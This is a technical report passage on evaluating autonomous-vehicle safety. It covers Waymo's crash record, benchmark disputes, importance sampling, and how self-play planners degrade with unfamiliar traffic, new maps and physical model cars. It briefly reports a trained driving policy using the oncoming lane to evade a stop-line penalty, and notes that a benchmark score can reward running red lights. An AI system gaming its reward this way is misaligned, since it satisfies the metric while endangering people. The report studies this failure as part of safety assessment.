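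### Waymo's 271 million miles

The strongest public record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94.82 percent. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones, and the percentages for individual cities imply that one of the three happened in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

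With only three crashes, chance matters. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 crashes expected from the human benchmark, that is a reduction of 85 to 99 percent, if the benchmark is correct.

The areas contribute very different amounts. The limits in this table come from the $3/n$ rule and its equivalents for one, two and three crashes.

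| Area | Million miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Waymo can report a 100 percent reduction for Atlanta, but its cars have not driven far enough there to rule out that they are more dangerous than human drivers.

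Waymo's record on deaths is inconclusive. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, a higher death rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. Two crashes are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million.

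Raifman's comparison is also somewhat unfair to Waymo. The national figure counts each death once across the mileage of all vehicles, whereas Waymo's count includes any fatal crash that involved one of its cars. Teoh and colleagues counted human drivers the same way as Waymo's cars and found 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 2.8 in 127 million miles. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

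### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police records, which omit many crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32 percent go unreported. It does not adjust the human rate for serious injuries, an omission that if anything favours the human drivers. In calculating the human rates, it also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes.

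Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such reportable crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent.

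The two studies still give very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo focused on the denser streets where its cars operate. Weighting by location is reasonable, but the size of the reduction then depends heavily on a statistical model.

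Even a large error in the benchmark would not overturn the result for serious injuries. If the 58 expected crashes were five times the true number, human drivers would still have had about 12, more than the upper end of Waymo's interval. Waymo also leaves crashes out of this category when it can't obtain a police report. If five such crashes had caused serious injuries, the reduction would still be at least 73 percent.

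Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Koopman notes that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty, and 81 percent of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied cars. Airbags in Waymo's cars open whether or not anyone is inside, so crashes in which an airbag opens are a useful check. Waymo had about 80 of these, against 437 expected, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction.

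Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, raised a more basic objection in Zipper's article. He said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. The IIHS study, which appeared six months later, partly addresses Liu's objection but still relies on Waymo's self-reported mileage.

The benchmark also describes the average driver, so Waymo's record can't show whether its cars meet the UN's criterion of a competent and careful human driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

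### Why the record does not transfer

Waymo's figures show that its service, as it operated in these cities, had far fewer serious crashes than average human driving there. They measure the combined effect of the sensors, the planner, the remote staff who help cars in difficulty and the company's choice of routes, so they can't show how much the planner contributed. They are also not evidence about another company's planner, even one trained in a similar way.

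Most other companies can't yet offer a comparable record. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for judging safety claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage by comparing the types of crash that happen, across all companies that report. The pattern is consistent with Waymo's finding that crashes at junctions and crashes with no other vehicle fell most, but this method can't show whether any company crashes less often overall.

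Results also vary by place. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where it has driven little, and none of its cities gets much snow. Liu adds that most of the driving was on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations.

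A new software version raises the same difficulty within one company. Waymo's total combines all versions since the service began, and Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a single version would need about 69 weeks without a death to reach 275 million miles. For serious injuries, where the benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, it would need about 14 million miles without such a crash, which the whole fleet drives in less than four weeks. Waymo says it judges each new version before release by separate tests and acceptance criteria, then uses the crash record to check that process.

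### Making rare events common

In simulation, a tester can make dangerous situations much more frequent and then correct for having done so. The correction is called importance sampling. Let $x$ be a complete test episode, meaning where every vehicle starts and what the other vehicles do at each step. Real traffic produces it with probability $f(x)$ and the altered simulator with probability $g(x)$. Let $C(x)$ be 1 if the planner crashes in that episode and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability in real traffic is then

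$$\sum_x f(x)\,C(x) = \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,C(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,C(x_i),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are episodes from the altered simulator. A crash in a situation that the tester has made 1,000 times more common therefore counts only a thousandth as much.

Suppose another driver cuts in aggressively in one of every 10,000 episodes of real traffic. The planner crashes in 5 percent of these episodes and in no others, so its true crash rate is 5 per million episodes. If the tester simulates 1,000 episodes with an aggressive cut-in in about half of them, about 25 end in a crash. Each crash has the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 25 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 5 per million. The estimate would typically be off by about 20 percent by chance. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million episodes to be as precise.

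The estimate is unbiased only if the altered simulator can produce every kind of crash that real traffic can and the tester knows $f$. If aggressive cut-ins really happen once in 2,000 episodes, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. Whether simulated drivers behave realistically enough is a separate question.

An unbiased method can still give a badly wrong answer in a single test. Suppose the planner also crashes in one of every 100,000 ordinary episodes, which adds 10 crashes per million and triples the true rate to 15. The test has only about 500 ordinary episodes, so there is a 99.5 percent chance that none of them ends in a crash, in which case the tester would still report 5 per million. For the same reason, a crash-free accelerated test doesn't by itself establish a tiny crash rate. With no crashes in the 500 ordinary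 episodes, the $3/n$ limit for ordinary driving is still 0.6 percent.

A tester who concentrates on situations that look dangerous to humans may miss those in which a neural network fails. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

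Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the Mcity test track. They first checked the simulated human traffic, which had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. They then ran about 3,500 laps with altered traffic and estimated that Autoware crashes 3,010 times per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware received the exact positions of all objects, so the estimate excludes perception errors. At that rate, Autoware crashes about every 330 miles, often enough for ordinary simulation to measure. The test is therefore weak evidence of how precise the method would be for a planner with a crash rate close to that of humans.

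During these laps, Autoware sometimes got stuck at a small roundabout after swerving around a car that was entering. Its developers fixed the fault once they heard about it. The fix was a clear benefit of the test, but it means the estimated crash rate applies only to the version before the fix.

### Searching for failures

In adversarial search, a program varies the other vehicles' starting positions and movements, keeps the changes that bring the planner closer to a crash, and repeats this until a crash happens. This can find a fault far faster than testing in random traffic, but the share of searches that end in a crash doesn't show how often the planner would crash in real driving. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator Liu and colleagues used, makes the same point about predefined scenarios, whose frequencies in testing don't match those in real driving.

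To estimate a failure rate from a search, testers need the real-world probability of each kind of failure found. Adding these up gives a lower limit on the rate, since the search may have missed other kinds. An upper limit would require proof that no others exist. Testers also have to exclude crashes that no driver could have avoided, because a simulated car that is aggressive enough can force a collision however the tested vehicle drives.

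Liu and colleagues handled this last problem carefully in a separate set of tests covering 14 driving tasks. For cut-ins, they used 11,701 recorded examples to see how hard humans brake, excluded cases that would require harder braking than any human had managed, and drew extra cases from the hardest that remained. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tasks. It collided in 79 percent of runs with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and in 46 percent of runs in which a car entered a roundabout ahead of it. These figures show serious weaknesses, but they depend on the testers' mix of cases, and the same software would have scored better with more easy ones.

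### Joint situations and coverage

Developers often support a safety claim by listing the situations they have tested. With several vehicles, such a list can cover only a tiny part of the situations that may arise. If each vehicle can be in $m$ distinguishable states, $N$ vehicles can be in $m^N$ joint states. A coarse description with ten positions and five speeds gives $m = 50$, so two cars have 2,500 joint states. The nine vehicles in Yan and Liu's merges have about $2\times10^{15}$, and the 16 cars at the roundabout have about $1.5\times10^{27}$. Treating the 16 cars as interchangeable still leaves at least 70 trillion.

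Each roundabout car has five state variables, so 16 cars have 80. Halving the step size used to discretize every variable multiplies the number of joint states by $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$. Small steps can matter, since Autoware got stuck at the roundabout only when the two cars were in a particular relative position.

Developers can reduce the number of tests by testing vehicles in pairs. Sixteen cars form only 120 pairs, and if the cars are identical, 2,500 tests would cover every pair of coarse states. But these tests miss any failure that involves three or more vehicles. Each car in *SigmaRL*, for example, observes only two others, so one of the most obvious ways for this design to fail is a collision with a car that the planner can't observe. Even a complete set of two-car tests would never include such a car.

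The $3/n$ rule avoids this problem because it depends on the number of random trials, $n$, and not on the number of possible situations. If the trials are drawn from the traffic in which the planner will operate, 3,000 collision-free episodes put an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate per episode, whether there are two vehicles or fifty.

Importance sampling loses some of this advantage as vehicles are added. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier account of the method by Liu's group, calculates an episode's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the other vehicles' actions at every step. The weights are therefore also products, and they vary more widely with every vehicle whose behaviour the tester alters. If each altered vehicle multiplies the average squared weight by 1.5, altering 15 of them multiplies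 it by about 440, and the estimate can become too erratic to use. The researchers avoid this by altering one vehicle at a time while the rest behave naturally. But crashes that require two other drivers to act unusually at the same moment then remain rare in the test, and these are a particular concern for a multi-vehicle planner.

A more defensible coverage claim is an estimate of how often the planner will meet a new type of situation. The Good-Turing method bases this estimate on the number of types that appear exactly once in a random sample. If 300 types appear once among 10,000 recorded interactions, about 3 percent of future interactions will be of a type not in the sample. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides situations into types. It also applies only while traffic stays the same, and deploying many copies of the planner would change the traffic.

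## Why good simulation results may not carry over to the road

A simulated collision rate measures how often a planner crashes in one simulator, with one kind of traffic and one set of roads. When researchers changed only the other drivers or only the map, collision rates rose roughly tenfold. In a laboratory, model cars collided about twelve times as often as they did in simulation. Tests that repeat the training conditions can't detect these increases, but an assessor can find many of them with fairly little effort by changing the conditions and comparing the results.

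### Practising only against copies

A policy trained by self-play learns behavior that works with copies of itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests how such a policy performs among different drivers. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, starts from nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. The planner under test controls one car and must reach the recorded car's final position, while a separate traffic model controls the other vehicles. One set contains 1,000 random scenes, and another contains the 1,000 with the most interaction, which the researchers scored by features such as crossing paths, nearby vehicles and time spent within three seconds of a collision.

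The simplest traffic model is the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula for how a driver follows the car ahead:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed its driver wants, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed. The car accelerates at up to $a$ on an empty road and brakes when the gap gets too small. With the benchmark's settings, it keeps a gap of about 18 metres when following at 10 m/s. It stays in its lane and responds only to the vehicle in front.

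The other models are more varied. SMART is a network that imitates recorded human driving. In replay, every car repeats its recorded path regardless of what the planner does. Three more models come from a separate self-play policy, set to drive aggressively, normally or cautiously.

The table gives the percentage of interactive scenes in which each planner caused a collision. The rule-based and hybrid planners are explained further on.

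| Other traffic | Self-play planner | Rule-based planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Aggressive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Normal | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| IDM | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| SMART | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Cautious | 5.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Replayed humans | 21.2 | 3.1 | 14.6 |

The self-play planner caused 5 collisions in 1,000 scenes when driving among copies of itself and 40 when driving among IDM traffic, a difference far too large to be chance. It did even worse among cautious drivers. A likely reason is that its copies drive assertively, so it rarely encountered hesitant cars in training. Testers who make the surrounding traffic more aggressive as a precaution could therefore miss the problem.

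Some of the collisions with replayed human drivers would not happen with real drivers, because a replayed car doesn't brake even if the planner pulls out in front of it. The rule-based planner caused far fewer collisions in the same traffic, but partly because it drove too cautiously. It reached its goal in only 21 percent of these scenes, compared with 64 percent for the self-play planner.

Longer training did not solve the problem. The researchers trained the policy for $10^{11}$ steps of a tenth of a second, or about 320 years of driving, and tested it at intervals. Its collision rate with copies of itself stayed near zero throughout. With IDM traffic, the rate was about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, produced an even larger gap between the two rates.

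An assessor can repeat this test with any planner by running the same scenes with several traffic models, including at least one the developer never used in training. The worst result matters more than the average, since nobody knows in advance which model best matches how local drivers behave.

The study also proposes a hybrid planner. At each step, a rule-based planner called PDM assumes that all other vehicles will keep their current speed and direction for four seconds. It generates 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If all 15 score zero, the hybrid planner instead simulates the self-play network's eight most probable actions for one second each and picks the best.

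The hybrid caused fewer collisions than the self-play network in all traffic except copies of that network. With IDM traffic, it still reached its goal in 67 percent of interactive scenes, compared with 25 percent for PDM alone. However, the largest drop in collisions, 88 percent, was with IDM traffic, and PDM uses the IDM formula to generate its 15 options. Collisions fell by only 37 percent with SMART traffic and 31 percent with replayed humans. The hybrid also offers no guarantee, because the network takes control when the rules yield no acceptable option.

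### Tests that a lane follower can pass

A planner can also score well because the test is easy. Val14, one of the most widely used planning tests, is a set of 1,118 scenes from the nuPlan driving dataset. PDM can't change lanes, yet it scores 92.1 out of 100. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* concludes that lane following with collision checks is enough to largely solve Val14. The hybrid scores 92.5, which is no real improvement, and the self-play network scores only 67.2.

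The ranking changes when the scenes require negotiation. On interPlan, a set of 80 hand-designed interactive scenes, PDM scores 41.7 and the self-play network 42.1. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, the network beats PDM under every traffic model. A score in the nineties on Val14 is therefore good evidence that a planner handles routine driving well, but almost no evidence that it can merge into dense traffic or get past a blocked lane.

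An assessor can run a simple lane follower on a developer's test set before accepting it. If the lane follower scores within a few points of the learned planner, the test doesn't measure the skill that the developer claims.

Simulation results also depend on scoring rules, and *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how much these differ between tests. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan score ignores red lights, deducts points for hard braking and strongly rewards progress. A planner can therefore improve its nuPlan score by running a red light, and no safety argument should count that as success.

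### Roads that were not in training

To isolate the effect of the map, Xu and colleagues trained some policies on the Neuweiler roundabout and others on an intersection without traffic signals, also in Aachen. They tested every policy on both maps, with the same simulated cars and no safety component to correct the policy's actions. They trained ten policies with each of three rewards. Two are the rewards already described, based on time to collision and on braking to a standstill. The third penalises actions that shrink the safety margin too fast in the next step.

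| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, other map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| Next-step margin | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Braking to a standstill | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The braking-based reward produced the safest policies on both maps, but their collision rate rose by the largest factor, about 12, from the training map to the other map. The time-to-collision policies got worse by a factor of only 1.5, largely because they were already poor. So an assessor can't estimate a planner's collision rate on unfamiliar roads by multiplying its rate on familiar roads by a standard correction. An assessor who compares designs only on familiar roads may also choose the wrong one, since the next-step reward did better than the time-to-collision reward on the training map but worse on the other.

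Training on one map is an extreme case. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on thousands of recorded scenes instead. Its collision rate was 0.38 percent on training scenes and 0.44 percent on 10,000 new ones, so the gap nearly disappeared. However, the new scenes came from the same dataset, and copies of the policy drove the other cars. The experiment shows that variety in road layout helps with new layouts, but it did not test whether it helps with new drivers. The collision rate is also still high. If 0.44 percent of cars collide within nine seconds, a car crashes on average at least once in about 34 minutes of driving.

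Developers can also train further on the road where they intend to operate. Xu and colleagues did this with early policies that collided 0.89 times per kilometre on average over both maps. Further training with the braking-based reward lowered the rate to roughly 0.04, but the simulated cars collided about once per kilometre during that training, which is acceptable only in simulation. The new map also becomes a training map, so an assessor needs another one for the test. The simplest safeguard is to keep some roads secret from the developer and report the results for each road separately.

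### Rules that the reward left out

The Tartu policies show that a planner can avoid collisions without learning traffic law. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which one car approaches a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approaches on a side road with a line where it should yield. The policy drove both cars. The cars never collided, but in 59 percent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road.

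When the researchers then hid the yield lines from the policy and reran the 63 scenes, its behaviour changed in only one. The policy had evidently learned to use other cues to decide who goes first. That works as long as both cars use the same cues, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

Hiding the input that a rule depends on is a useful way to test whether a planner follows the rule. If a developer claims that the planner obeys yield signs, removing the signs from its input should change how it drives where those signs stand. If its driving doesn't change, the planner isn't using the signs, even if it has few collisions.

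The policy was similarly unreliable around pedestrians. When a pedestrian waited at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39 percent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 percent, passed behind them in 71 percent, and drove across in front of them in 15 percent. The reward contained no term for yielding to pedestrians, so consistent yielding would have been surprising.

The higher-scoring of the two Tartu policies got 30 out of 100 on a standard set of routes in CARLA, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' system. The Tartu study's Transformer policy hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, so collisions do not explain the difference. The Transformer policy's main problems were signs, lights and navigation. Of 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, 14 percent created a dangerous situation. In most of the rest, the policy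 did not need to interact with anyone or stopped in the wrong place.

About 16 percent of the red-light violations came from the cars that used the oncoming lane to avoid the stop line and its penalty. The other 84 percent probably came from a difference between the training simulator and CARLA. The training simulator penalized a car for touching the line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also counts a violation if a car has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red. Assessors can't tell from a violation count alone whether a policy is evading the penalty or has learned a slightly different rule. They have to watch a sample of the violations, and they should compare both versions of the rule with the law.

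For the first fault, Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red in any lane. They have no similar remedy for failing to yield because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

Gigaflow has the strongest published result for self-play. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, its policy drives more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. The Tartu study notes that an incident here means a collision or leaving the road, and that the test was also self-play. The figure therefore applies to traffic made up of copies of the policy, the same setting in which BehaviorBench's self-play planner looked nearly perfect.

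Gigaflow's training was much more varied than BehaviorBench's. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world, on eight maps that the program stretched, sheared and mirrored at random. Each road user had its own reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights and a few drove against the traffic. The policy received noisy observations and no information about the other drivers' goals or weights. However, *TerraZero* points out that all the maps were synthetic. Pedestrians and cyclists also moved according to the same equations as cars, as *SHRED* points out, so a simulated pedestrian couldn't step sideways off a kerb.

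The tests with unfamiliar traffic are more informative. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, Gigaflow's policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes with IDM traffic. The researchers examined each collision and attributed 56 percent to IDM cars behaving in ways the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into its car, and 42 percent to scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping. That left five collisions that the policy caused and could have avoided.

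Five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenes is a very good result, but it doesn't support a rate of one per 3 million kilometres. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so together they cover at most 4,400 kilometres, or one avoidable collision per 880 kilometres or less. Some of the five also involved perception errors or odd behaviour by the IDM cars. Even with no collisions, 4,400 kilometres would be far too short to confirm a rate of one per 3 million.

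Both the classification of the collisions and the 3 million kilometres come from Gigaflow's developers, and their code is not public. The Tartu project is a partial reproduction with open software and a smaller network. Its Transformer policy trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow, and collided in 2.2 percent of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43 percent. The Tartu team changed the maps and the network as well as the amount of training, so the higher collision rate doesn't refute the original result. One unexplained difference is that Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although as far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights much as they did.

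### From simulation to model cars

Physical tests of multi-vehicle policies are rare, because many cars have to run at the same time and will sometimes crash. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested policies on 1:18-scale cars, each 22 centimetres long, without further training ("zero-shot"). The map has an intersection in the middle, a motorway loop around it and ramps between them. An overhead camera measures each car's position.

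The team trained three policies in *SigmaRL* on the intersection alone. In each of three settings, they ran every policy three times from each of three starting arrangements, for 27 runs of 18 seconds with three cars. The settings were the training simulator, the laboratory, and a more detailed simulator (a "digital twin") whose vehicle model they had fitted to recordings of the real cars. Both simulators used the starting positions measured in the laboratory runs.

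| | Training simulator | Digital twin | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
| Metres outside the lane per 100 m | 46 | 39 | 41 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

In the laboratory, the cars had one collision about every 22 metres of combined driving, or 100 car lengths. The simulation results suggested one about every 270 metres. Lane-keeping was slightly better on the real cars, because both the twin and the laboratory use an extra controller that smooths the policy's commands. One measure can therefore improve while another gets much worse.

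The increase from the simulator to the laboratory is clear, but the increase from the twin to the laboratory is less certain because results varied a lot between runs. If the 27 runs were independent, the difference between 2.10 in the twin and 4.49 in the laboratory would be about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The twin has both a more realistic vehicle model and an extra controller, so comparing it with the simulator doesn't separate their effects.

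All three settings used the same unfamiliar roads, so the roads can't explain the differences between the settings, though they may have raised all three rates. Beerwerth and colleagues cite earlier tests in which unfamiliar roads had only a small effect, but Xu and colleagues later found a twelvefold increase, which makes a small effect doubtful.

These rates can't be converted directly to full-size traffic, because friction, inertia and delays don't shrink in proportion to a car's length, and the policies received positions from a ceiling camera instead of onboard sensors. The test may also make the policies look safer than they are, because the team limited it to three cars after trial runs with five produced too many collisions.

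For a full-size planner, the equivalent test would start on a closed track with soft dummy vehicles. The assessor would record the developer's predictions for each run beforehand, including the closest distance between vehicles, and compare them with what happened. Measuring the closest distance gives information on every run, not just the few that end in contact.

### What the remedies achieve

Developers' three main remedies are more variety in simulated drivers and vehicles, a small amount of human data, and more training. The evidence is clearest for human data.

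Varied reward weights produce varied drivers. Late in the Tartu training, 49 percent of collisions involved at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19 percent of random pairs would include one. The other cars therefore got practice with careless drivers. But Sisask and colleagues did not report a comparison with fixed weights, and Gigaflow's benchmark scores reflect the combined effect of its varied weights, maps, noise and enormous amount of training, so it remains unclear how much varying the weights improves safety.

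Varying how the cars respond had a clearer effect. The Tartu team changed each simulated car's steering and acceleration by up to 10 percent in either direction, without giving the policy the values. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured the effect of human data directly. They first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate recorded human driving. Then they trained a new policy by self-play, with an added penalty for departing from the anchor:

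$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_o\!\left[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\right]$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. The first term is the usual self-play objective, $\tau(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the anchor chooses action $a$ given observation $o$, and $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the corresponding probability for the policy. Suppose the only choices are to brake or to continue, and the anchor brakes with probability 0.9. The sum is then zero if the policy also brakes with probability 0.9, 0.37 if it brakes with probability 0.5, and 1.76 if it brakes with probability 0.1. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the sum counts relative to the reward.

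The share of scenes in which the policy caused a collision with replayed humans fell from 2.1 percent to 1.4 percent with ten minutes of human driving, and to 0.7 percent with 30 minutes. It was 0.6 percent with three hours and 0.8 percent with 30 hours, so most of the benefit came from the first half hour. Collisions also became milder, as the share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23 to 2 percent.

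However, the policy with 30 minutes of data left the road in 1.4 percent of scenes, up from 0.6 percent, which offsets more than half of the reduction in collisions if the two count equally. The human-anchored policies also took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for pure self-play. Some of the improvement may come from driving more slowly, although slower driving is closer to what humans do. On the 200 hardest scenes, the policies still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent.

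These rates aren't comparable with those of BehaviorBench, where a pure self-play planner caused collisions with replayed humans in 9.5 percent of random scenes rather than 2.1 percent. Both studies used Waymo's recordings and related software, but they differed in their training rewards and definitions of fault. To compare two developers' planners, an assessor should run both in the same test.

*SPACeR* applies a similar idea with a large model of human driving as the anchor. The newer study used only a small amount of data, which makes the remedy practical for a developer entering a new city. It is still unclear whether the remedy works with people who react, as opposed to recordings.

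More training helps with conditions that the simulator contains. Gigaflow's scores on three benchmarks rose with experience before levelling off. BehaviorBench found that more training did not improve performance in unfamiliar traffic, but its longest training run was about a tenth the length of Gigaflow's, and its planner had fixed reward weights. The two results are compatible if more training helps mainly when the simulated traffic is varied enough.

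*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* extends self-play to camera images, which most of these experiments leave out. The policy first learns from simple pictures in which vehicles are plain boxes, and the researchers then retrain only its perception on real images. Without any human trajectories, it completed 50.1 percent of each route on average in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, compared with 49.8 percent for the same type of network trained on human driving. More self-play improved the results. But both networks left about half the distance unfinished, and the test was still in simulation.

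### How to validate a simulator

Validating a simulator means showing that its errors are too small to change the conclusion drawn from it. A simulator may be accurate enough to compare two planners but not to estimate a crash rate. Validation therefore starts with identifying the quantities that the safety argument relies on, such as stopping distance or the smallest gap between vehicles, and setting a tolerance for each.

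Vehicle motion is the easiest part of a simulator to check. Engineers record a real car's commands and movements, feed the same commands to the simulated car and compare the paths. They should do this with drives that were not used to fit the model. How closely the paths must match depends on how much room the planner leaves around the car. An unmodelled braking delay of 0.1 seconds shifts a car by 1.4 metres at 50 km/h, which is harmless if the planner leaves a gap of ten metres but not if it leaves one metre.

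Simulated drivers are harder to validate, because real people never face the same situation twice. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark, handles this statistically by simulating each recorded scene 32 times and comparing features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other objects with those in the recording. Scored this way on BehaviorBench's scenes, the real recordings get 0.80 and random actions get 0.41. SMART gets 0.74, IDM 0.67 and the basic self-play policy 0.64.

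A high realism score doesn't mean that simulated drivers crash as rarely as real ones. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) noted that the two leading entries in the 2024 challenge had collisions in 5 to 6 percent of scenes, whereas the recorded humans had almost none. If simulated drivers cause 50 crashes in 1,000 scenes and the planner causes one, the planner's crash is easy to miss. Simulated drivers can also be too accommodating. If they always make room, a planner that pushes in will look safe.

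Replaying recorded human driving in the same test is a good control. According to figures in the Tartu study, when the human driver's own path is replayed in Waymax among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a collision occurs in 0.61 percent of scenes. Gigaflow's rate is lower, at 0.43 percent, even though the human drivers presumably crashed in hardly any of these scenes on the road. At rates this low, most collisions must therefore come from the simulator, and the test can't show which of two very good planners is safer.

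The last step is to check predicted outcomes against real ones. The simulated human traffic in the Mcity tests had almost the same crash rate as Michigan's real traffic. This supports using it to model ordinary human driving, but not to predict how people would react to an unfamiliar automated car. The digital twin of the model cars arguably failed a similar check. Although it was fitted to real vehicle recordings and the starting positions were matched, it predicted fewer than half the collisions that occurred.

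Engineers also have to repeat these checks with the trained planner, because reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator's errors. A vehicle model may be accurate for human driving but wrong for the sharp, fast manoeuvres that a policy discovers. The early Tartu cars, for example, took bends at impossible speeds, which a comparison based only on human driving might never have included.

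## What convergence of training can and cannot guarantee

Even a correct proof that training converges would not show that the trained cars are safe. The strongest convergence results show that no car could raise its own average reward by changing only its own policy, and cars can meet that condition while crashing regularly. These results also apply only to special kinds of games and to policies simpler than the neural networks developers use. Yan and Liu have tried to extend them to driving, but their proof has gaps and does not cover the network they tested.

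### A stable policy that crashes

Two cars approach a one-lane gap from opposite sides, and each must go or yield. A car that goes alone gets a reward of 1, and a car that yields gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets $-c$. Each cell gives car 1's reward, then car 2's.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 goes | $-c$, $-c$ | 1, 0 |
| Car 1 yields | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

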